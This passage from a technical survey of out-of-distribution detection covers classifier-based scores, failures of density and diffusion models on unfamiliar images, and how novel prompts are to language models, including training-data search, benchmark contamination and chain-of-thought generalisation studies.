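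They used these features to explain the scores of 857 images of unfamiliar objects. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to an object and support its class contributed 6.2 less to the logit than they do for an average familiar image. Features that respond to something's absence and count against the class lowered the logit by another 1.1, and the other object-related features lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all the images, the contribution of the supporting features accounted for nearly all the variation in the detection score. The unfamiliar images that the detector scored as most familiar activated the supporting features even more than an average familiar image did.

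Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

| Prediction | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which also counts features irrelevant to the class | Six known and four novel classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.883 against 0.597 |
| Hiding a familiar object should make it look novel | Familiar objects blurred, novel objects left clear | Fell from 0.671 to 0.540 |
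| Training on extra classes should help, by producing more informative features | Ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, with 80 extra classes in training | Rose from 0.757 to 0.886 |

The blurring test is the most convincing, because it changes only how much of a familiar object is visible. The other results have competing explanations. Irrelevant features would hurt the Mahalanobis score whether or not the maximum logit depends on familiarity, and the size of the gap varies with the set-up. For example, the Mahalanobis score did much better in OpenOOD's near-OOD test on CIFAR-10. Training on extra classes could also help by giving the network features that describe the novel objects, but the novel images still activated fewer features after the extra training, and the Mahalanobis score reached only 0.588.

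*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports two results that further support the familiarity hypothesis. Detectors trained on MNIST rejected noise more easily than handwritten characters from other alphabets, and detectors trained on CIFAR-10 rejected cropped OOD images, which had lost their overall structure, more easily than shrunken ones. But almost any theory of detection would predict that inputs with less in common with the training data are easier to reject.

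The hypothesis implies some specific failures. If a photograph contains a dog and an unfamiliar machine, the dog can activate enough familiar features for the detector to accept the whole image. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. The classifier also confidently mistakes unfamiliar classes for known ones that they closely resemble, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". This is much like feature collapse, as with the dogs and cats, but the explanation focuses on which features are active.

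Dietterich and Guyer think this limitation may be inherent in learning features from data that contain no novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens later seemed unable to see contours in the other direction. Garrepalli's oracle suggests that image classifiers are less limited than those kittens, because their features often contain information about new classes that the maximum logit doesn't use.

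### Information lost in the last layer

A classifier computes the logit for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. A feature with a weight near zero hardly affects the logit, however active it is. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that such weights are useful for classification but hide evidence of novelty. They call this the *attenuation hypothesis*. For example, a feature that matters for recognising boats may have almost no weight for dogs. If an input that looks like a dog strongly activates that feature, the dog logit barely changes.

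Their score compares an image with the average training image of its predicted class $m$, both before and after weighting. If $F$ is the feature vector and $W_m$ holds the weights for the class, they form the list $C = (F,\; F \odot W_m)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The score is

$$S(x) = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(C, \mu_m)\big)$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the average of $C$ over correctly classified training images of class $m$, $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\lambda$ is the maximum logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

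Suppose a class has weights (1, 1, 0.01) and its average image has features (4, 4, 0), which give a logit of 8. A new image with features (4, 4, 9) has a logit of 8.09, so judged by its logit it looks slightly more familiar than the average image. But the second factor of the score compares unweighted features, so the unexpected 9 lowers the comparison from 1 for the average image to 0.83 for the new one.

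Rabinowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in one ImageNet class. They compared 40 real members of the class with the unfamiliar NINCO images that a large network assigned to it most confidently. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the members and 8.14 for the NINCO images, but the average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. This single class illustrates the pattern but does not measure overall performance. Across five networks and several OOD collections, they report statistically significant improvements over earlier methods, and removing either half of the comparison made the results worse.

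Their work also complicates the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer describe novel images as producing weaker features, but PostMax, an earlier detector, relies on the opposite pattern and works well on some large networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern is universal, so they compare each image with its own predicted class. The attenuation hypothesis can explain some of the gap between the maximum logit and Garrepalli's oracle, but it does not help with full feature collapse, because the score for (1, 50) in the two-coordinate example would still equal the score for (1, 0).

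### Earlier layers and the input itself

Earlier layers of a network may still contain information missing from its final features. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) passed features from each layer of a range of image networks through the relevant network's final step and used the resulting confidence as a score. A single earlier layer rarely beat the last one. The final step was trained only on the last layer's features, so this test may underestimate what the earlier layers contain. An oracle trained separately on each layer would be a fairer measure.

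Averaging scores from several layers worked better for some networks. For CLIP, Meza De la Jara and colleagues always included the last layer and chose the others without OOD data, by looking for the combination that gave familiar images the most tightly bunched scores. With ImageNet as the familiar data, this lowered the average FPR@95 of one version of CLIP from 42% to 31%. The rate fell from 57% to 26% on textures but rose from 37% to 46% on one collection of scenes. Tight bunching is an imperfect guide, because a useless score that gave every image the same value would be bunched as tightly as possible.

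Vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers hardly improved. Their layers were more alike, and the earlier ones spread probability almost evenly over all the classes. The evidence that earlier layers help therefore comes mostly from CLIP, and the larger CLIP model got worse when the average included too many layers.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, measure novelty using the input itself. They use a type of network whose entire computation on a given input is equivalent to multiplying it by a single set of weights, which show which parts of the input the network used. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. When the two point in very different directions, much of the input played no part in the answer, and they treat that unused part as evidence of novelty. In the two-coordinate example, the weights are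 proportional to (1, 0), so the score is 0 for the input (1, 0) and 0.98 for (1, 50), which no feature-based score could detect as novel.

Sivaprasad and Fritz add this novelty score to a nearest-neighbour distance between features. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies than the previous best method on difficult tests. On MVTec, a collection of photographs of factory products with small defects, the combination had an AUROC of 0.893. This is above most general methods but well below the 0.991 of PatchCore, which compares small patches of each image. To detect new kinds of object, they apply the comparison to a late layer instead of the pixels, so the method still cannot detect anything the network discarded before that layer.

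An unexplained part of the input can also be harmless. If the second coordinate had varied widely in training, (1, 50) would be an ordinary example of class B, but the network would still ignore that coordinate and the novelty score would still be 0.98.

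## Experiments with models that estimate how probable an input is

A *density model* learns a function $p(x)$ that is high where the training source produces many inputs and low where it produces few. It is trained without labels and has to model every pixel, so it should be less likely to miss what is new about an input than a classifier, which can discard anything that doesn't help it choose a label. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model as a detector by rejecting any input whose density falls below a threshold. This needs no OOD examples, and it seems to address the problem directly, since an input that the training source would hardly ever produce probably came from somewhere else.

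Neural networks eventually made it possible to fit densities to photographs. A *flow* uses an invertible network $f$ to turn an image into an equally long list of numbers, which should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. The log density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Other models include PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and the *variational autoencoder*, which gives a lower bound on the density. Researchers usually report *bits per dimension*, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher density.

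### The CIFAR-10 reversal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, then measured the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

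The gap between house numbers and test photographs adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 pixel values. An average house number therefore has roughly $10^{994}$ times the density of an average test photograph, so a detector that rejects inputs with low densities would reject the photographs first.

PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder had the same problem. Models trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. Averaging five Glow models hardly changed the gap, and it was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

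At first the stretching term in the formula looked responsible, because house numbers scored much higher on it. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, the reversal remained. They traced it to variance. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. A plain Gaussian model shows why this matters. If the model has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, and ID and OOD inputs share its mean but have variances $s_{in}^2$ and $s_{out}^2$, the average log density of OOD inputs is higher by

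$$\frac{d\,(s_{in}^2 - s_{out}^2)}{2\sigma^2}$$

With 3,072 coordinates, $\sigma^2 = s_{in}^2 = 1$ and $s_{out}^2 = 0.8$, the difference is 307, which multiplies the density by $e^{307}$. If this explanation is right, moving pixels towards mid-grey should make any image more probable, and it did for both collections. But the derivation for Glow relies on a rough local approximation and covers only the constant-stretching version.

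### Simple images and predictable pixels

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the reversal to image complexity. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The density under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the images became simpler. Across 12 image collections, the correlation between density and compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so file size alone would have been about as good a detector as density.

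Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values. A compressor that reduces an image to $L$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so $S$ compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. An image counts as novel if the general-purpose model gives it a high probability relative to the trained model's.

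| AUROC against CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

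The correction fixes the reversal but helps much less with unfamiliar objects. CIFAR-10's test images, in the last row, are in-distribution, so their AUROC should be 0.5, but the corrected Glow score gives 0.618. Part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably due to those images being absent from the training set, rather than to their new classes. PixelCNN++ barely distinguishes training images from test images, but it also barely detects CIFAR-100.

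Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in the network's architecture. Each layer of a flow like Glow leaves some of its input values, $x_{id}$, unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

$$y = \big(x_{change} + t(x_{id})\big) \cdot e^{s(x_{id})}$$

A larger $s$ raises the density through the stretching term, but it also magnifies $y$, which lowers the Gaussian density unless $-t$ closely predicts $x_{change}$. An image therefore gets a high density when the layers can predict some of its pixels from others. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any image. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Simple images also get high densities because their pixels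 are the easiest to predict.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid half of the image at a time, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. Later layers still predicted the missing half of a digit almost perfectly, because earlier layers had encoded information about it in the other half. Detection improved when they narrowed the networks that compute $s$ and $t$. They also successfully trained flows directly to give one collection high densities and another low ones. The architecture can therefore represent the difference, but ordinary training doesn't produce a flow that does.

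### Typical sets

A point can have a high density even though samples almost never fall near it. The densest point of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is its centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates, which average 1, so the distance is about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6, and nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The density at the centre is $e^{500}$ times the density at 31.6, but samples practically never land near the centre because the region has so little volume.

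In a later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggest that house numbers are like the centre of this Gaussian. Their earlier figures allow a rough check. House numbers take 2.389 bits per dimension under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 but only 2.057 under a Glow trained on house numbers. The difference is about 1,020 bits per image, so typical house numbers together account for at most about $2^{-1020}$ of the CIFAR-10 model's probability. Each has a high density, but together they occupy so little volume that the model's samples never look like house numbers.

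The proposed remedy is to accept only the *typical set*, the inputs whose log density is close to the average. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test reports novelty if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - H \right| > \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ on the training set and held-out ID samples determine $\epsilon$. A density that is too high now counts as novel as well. With about 1% false alarms, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR photographs almost the same densities as faces, so no batch size would have helped. Kirichenko and colleagues add that it is rarely realistic to assume that a whole batch is either ID or OOD.

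It is also unclear why typicality should depend on density. Li and colleagues point out that other properties of Gaussian samples, such as the average of the coordinates, are just as predictable.

| Point in 1,000 dimensions | Distance from the centre | Average coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A typical sample | about 31.6 | within about 0.1 of 0 |
| The centre | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, ..., 1) | 31.6 | 1 |

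A test based on distance rejects the centre and accepts (1, 1, ..., 1), while a test based on the average does the opposite.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models estimate the density of house numbers wrongly. The source of CIFAR-10 would presumably never produce a house number, however many images we drew from it. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one.

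A model can make this mistake and still fit the training source extremely well. Suppose the true source picks evenly among a million images, and the model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly above the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ of each ID image, so the model ranks the OOD images above the ID images. The average log probability of ID images falls by only 0.01. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the ranking, and the model would generate an OOD image only once in 10,000 samples.

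Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained PixelCNN++ to assign lower density to particular OOD images, and it still assigned high density to ID images. A model can therefore fit the training source well without assigning higher density to OOD images than to ID images.

The weak point is the claim that the supports are disjoint, which is admittedly untestable. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make the supports overlap.

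Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) prefer the typical-set explanation. Their new outlier test worked with the existing kind of model, which suggests that the failure of simpler tests need not mean the model is badly calibrated. But this success is weak evidence for either side, because a test that rejects unusually high densities would reject house numbers even if the model was wrong to give them such densities.

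### What a perfect density leaves out

Suppose that the model is perfect and that the supports do overlap. Detection by density then depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. If an invertible function $f$ changes the scale of a single measurement $x$, the new density is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

For example, let $x$ be a brightness between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so that bright values are more common.

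| Scale used to record brightness | Density at $x = 0.1$ | Density at $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

All of these scales contain the same information, but the dark value looks novel on the first scale, ordinary on the second and extremely familiar on the third. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates makes any density uniform if it is positive throughout a convex region, in any number of dimensions. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then find any outliers. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. (The smoothness assumptions that made detection learnable in the earlier proofs depend on coordinates too.)

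This problem disappears if OOD inputs lie outside the support, because a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates. It also doesn't arise for digital images, which have probabilities rather than densities, because relabelling the images doesn't change their probabilities. But someone still has to decide which differences between inputs matter. Li and colleagues describe a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the animals are dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, a model of breeds gives each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed, a difference that is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other species.

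A detector ideally needs the odds that an input is OOD. With $q$ as the density of the OOD source and $\alpha$ as the share of OOD inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A change of coordinates divides $q$ and $p$ by the same factor, so the ratio $q/p$ stays the same. Knowing the density $p$ alone gives only the denominator of this ratio.

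Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ID source that is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and an OOD source $N(2,1)$. Rejecting low values of the true ID density means rejecting points far from 0 in either direction. Its AUROC is the chance that an OOD sample $y$ is farther from 0 than an ID sample $x$. This happens when $y - x$ and $y + x$ have the same sign. Divided by $\sqrt{2}$, these are independent Gaussians with mean $\sqrt{2}$ and variance 1, so

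$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \big(1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2})\big)^2 = 0.855$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian sample is below $z$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{2x-2}$$

which rises with $x$. A detector that uses it just treats larger numbers as more novel, and its AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 0.921. The two scores disagree most clearly at −3, which is rare for the ID source but about 3,000 times rarer for the OOD source. Density ranks it as very novel, while the ratio ranks it as very familiar.

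The ratio does better only because it includes the location of the OOD source. If that source were $N(-2,1)$, the same ratio would have an AUROC of 0.079, while density would still have 0.855. If OOD inputs were equally likely to come from either side, the correct ratio would rank points by their distance from 0, exactly as density does, and no score could do better than 0.855. Density is therefore a reasonable choice when the side is unknown, but using it still requires an assumption about where OOD inputs lie.

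### Better density models and worse detectors

An incorrect model can detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the correct one. In the same example, Li and colleagues model the ID source as $N(\mu, 1)$ and vary $\mu$. The true value is 0, but detection is best as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, because the density then falls as $x$ rises.

They looked for the same conflict in neural networks. They fitted the density model behind the Mahalanobis score, a mixture of Gaussians with one for each class, to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet. Then they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This worsened the fit to ID features but steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. In another experiment, they trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit detected these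 images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

These results show that a density model that fits better doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs better. They don't show how well a perfect density model of the images themselves would work, because the Gaussian mixture can only use features that the classifier kept, and even the best RealNVP may be far from the true density.

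### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise added to training images in many small steps. Its average error at this task gives a bound on the log density, so it can also serve as a detection score. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects this bound too, mainly through the steps with little noise. The paper corrects for complexity with a likelihood ratio and reports results comparable to those of the best generative detectors of the time.

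Li and colleagues tested the uncorrected error of the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. This error detected iNaturalist's plants reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately even though it had not trained on them, much as flows predict the hidden pixels of unfamiliar images.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents a newer method, DISC, which takes several measures of similarity at different noise levels during denoising and keeps them as a list instead of adding them up. With a model trained on butterflies, a measure of structure separated flipped and partly blacked-out pictures from ordinary ones. A measure of perceptual similarity fell more sharply for CIFAR photographs than for the partly blacked-out pictures. The paper reports that DISC matches or beats leading detectors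 on images and tables of data, and can also tell kinds of shift apart. Existing scores distinguish kinds of shift poorly. In the paper's tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they separated ID from OOD inputs well, but the scores of different OOD collections overlapped heavily.

The theoretical case for DISC extends a proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that any single score is useless against some OOD sources. For example, moving each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto the diagonal line, without changing its distance from the centre, creates an obviously different source. But the densities of the moved samples under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so a density score does no better than chance at telling the two sources apart. Using several measurements leaves fewer undetectable sources than using one, but the proof's construction also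 works for a list of measurements unless the list identifies every input uniquely. Good results for DISC would therefore show that its measurements suit the tested shifts, not that the density itself detects novelty.

### Separating a bad model from the wrong question

If estimation error causes the reversal, more accurate models should eventually give house numbers low densities without any correction or OOD examples. The usual measure of accuracy, the density of held-out ID images, is a poor way to track this, because a change of only 0.01 in average log probability was enough to reverse the ranking in the example with a million images. If density is the wrong score, detection should fail even when the density is exactly right. Nobody knows the exact density of real photographs, so testing this directly requires an artificial source whose density is known.

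Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source of the data, so the true density was known. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for 50 epochs. On new images from the source, the second model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension, against 3.45 for the true density. When celebrity faces were the OOD inputs, the true density detected them with an AUROC of 0.96, and the less accurate second model with 0.98. The second model's densities were lower than the true ones for both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for faces.

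House numbers would probably be a much harder test. The source's own images average 3.45 bits per dimension, while house numbers averaged 2.389 under the similar Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained, and fewer bits mean a higher density. If the source scored house numbers similarly, its exact density would rank most of them as more familiar than its own images. Estimation error could not explain this, because the model is the source. The result would prove that a perfect density can fail on realistic-looking data, but not that it fails on real photographs, whose source may give house numbers a density of zero.

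## Language models: very large training sets and unfamiliar prompts

A language model is a density model for text. It reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and like PixelCNN it predicts each piece from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for any string of tokens. Almost all possible strings are new to the model, even when its training set contains trillions of tokens.

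A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens. A training set of $10^{13}$ tokens contains at most about $10^{13}$ of them, or one in $10^{37}$, because only one ten-token string starts at each position. Even for three-token strings, the training set can cover no more than 1% of the possibilities.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so text that people wrote is a fairer test. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) compared documents held out from the Pile, a public text collection, with 360 billion tokens of its training data. They first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones. For each held-out token, they then measured how much of the text just before it also appeared in the training data. The median match was six tokens long, so a prompt of a few hundred tokens is almost certain to be new as a whole.

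Much of what models write is new in this sense too. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that generated sequences of more than six words almost never appeared in the training data. Shorter sequences were new less often in the models' text than in human text. In one comparison, 17–22% of the models' three-word sequences were new, against 31% in human text. Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found roughly the reverse with other models, whose text was less novel than human text for sequences longer than four tokens and more novel for shorter ones. Whether models copy more than people do evidently depends on the model and the data.

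### Islands, lakes and bays

Nearly every long prompt is absent from the training set, so absence does little to identify the unfamiliar ones. A better rule is hard to find. Looking for unknown tokens doesn't work, because every prompt is made of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The question of whether a piano made of butter would stay in tune in a sauna has probably never appeared in any training set, but its words are ordinary and common knowledge about butter is enough to answer it. A prompt that repeats one word a thousand times seems more foreign, even though the word is familiar.

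Another option is to call a prompt OOD if it is unusual enough to produce an unreasonable answer. People often use the term this way, but it makes failure part of the definition, so the definition can't be used to test whether new prompts cause failures.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, argues that a two-way split into ID and OOD is too coarse. The post compares the training data to an island, using the example of a network that recognises forks. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a *lake*, because training examples surround it but none has four tines. If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with six is in a *bay*, because it is familiar in every respect but one. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea.

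In the earlier example of four samples on a line, a convex hull would accept the new point at 4 even though it was in a lake. The number of tines is an obvious dimension to check, but a prompt can differ from the training data in topic, wording, length, language or the reasoning it requires, and nobody has a complete list of such dimensions.

### Searching the training set

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can check what it contains. Infini-gram searches this data with a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The entries that begin with "an" are next to each other, so finding the first and last gives the count, two. A search that halves the list at each step needs about 40 comparisons for a trillion entries. For 1.4 trillion tokens,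 the index fills about 10 terabytes, and counting a string takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A string that is missing from the data still has a place in the alphabetical order, and one of its two neighbours there shares the longest possible beginning with it. "Anb" would go between "anana" and "banana", so its longest match is "an". *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this to trace answers from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. It finds the longest match starting at each position in the answer, keeps the least common matches, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

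In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tracing system found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. This match doesn't show that OLMo copied the step, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can complete a text word for word even when it was not in their training set. The paper counts a text as a member of the training set if it shares at least one sequence of $n$ tokens with that set, so the choice of $n$ partly determines which texts count as new.

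Exact search also misses many near matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source, because each renamed variable splits a match in two. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool that also finds near matches, flagged 36 benchmark questions that exact search had missed, and manual checks confirmed that several had an equivalent in the training data.

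Most developers don't publish their training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test that works without it. If the questions in a benchmark have no natural order, a model that never trained on the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, by the same reasoning as for conformal p-values. The test can't detect training on reworded questions or on questions that appeared one at a time.

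Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common reworded benchmark questions are in training data. They searched 260 gigabytes of the language model Olmo 3's training text for passages close in meaning to benchmark questions. Another language model then judged whether each passage was a *semantic duplicate*, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark question. They found duplicates for all the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

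The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only 1% of the main training data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge may also have accepted false duplicates, which would make the figures too high. The search compared each problem with up to 500 passages. With 500 passages, a judge that wrongly accepted 1 in 200 would find at least one false duplicate for about 92% of problems, if its errors were independent. A stronger model rechecked the accepted passages, which should have removed many of these errors.

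The same study then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on passages that were only close in meaning barely helped. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 or 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, though Olmo 3 was near chance on it and might not have shown a small gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalisation*. A question can therefore be of a familiar kind even if the training set doesn't contain it in any wording.

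### Models trained on known data

Researchers can control what is new to a model by training it from scratch on data they made themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. They built their data from short strings of letters and two operations. *Rotate* replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and *shift* moves the first letter to the end. Rotating CODE gives PBQR, and shifting PBQR gives BQRP. The model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

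On pairs of operations from its training data, the model got every step and answer right. On new pairs, it almost never got both right:

| Pairs in training | New pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
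| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Rotating twice restores the original letters, so the correct answer in the second row was already in the question. In the last two rows, the model apparently applied the operations in the order it had learned, and its answers were right only because the order doesn't affect the result.

A model trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Inserting a meaningless token made performance worse too. But a little training on the missing operations, about 15 examples in 100,000, was enough for the model to learn them quickly. The pattern was similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion *parameters* (adjustable weights), and for two larger existing models that Zhao and colleagues trained further on the same kind of data.

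They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data, and they support this with a limit on the error at test time:

$$R_{test} \le \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{train}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error on any example, $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test sources, and $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails. If the test problems could never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error. Any result from perfect answers to complete failure is then within the limit, so it can't explain why the models failed.

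Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and switching when one fails. Goedecke also considers a model of about 600,000 parameters too small to support much of a conclusion about reasoning models, and points out that people also do badly outside their own field. The experiments with larger models partly address the objection about size, but not the objection that the task doesn't require reasoning.

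The narrow training data may be the more serious problem. A model trained on only three pairs of operations can memorise them, so it has little need to learn that operations combine freely. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) used five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing repeated symbols. They trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on short chains of operations and tested it on longer ones.

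| Training chains | Accuracy on 3 / 5 / 7 / 9 operations, with written steps | Without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | 92% / 63% / 36% / 22% | 11% / 7% / 3% / 1% |
| 3 operations | 99% / 96% / 89% / 79% | 76% / 30% / 11% / 5% |
| 3 and 5 operations | 100% / 98% / 94% / 90% | 51% / 27% / 12% / 6% |

Five operations allow 125 chains of three but almost two million chains of nine, so training could not have covered most of the longest test chains. When Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the longer training chains and showed it only on its own, accuracy on chains of nine was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. They also prove that the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. A model that handles each step reliably may therefore also handle a new chain of familiar steps.

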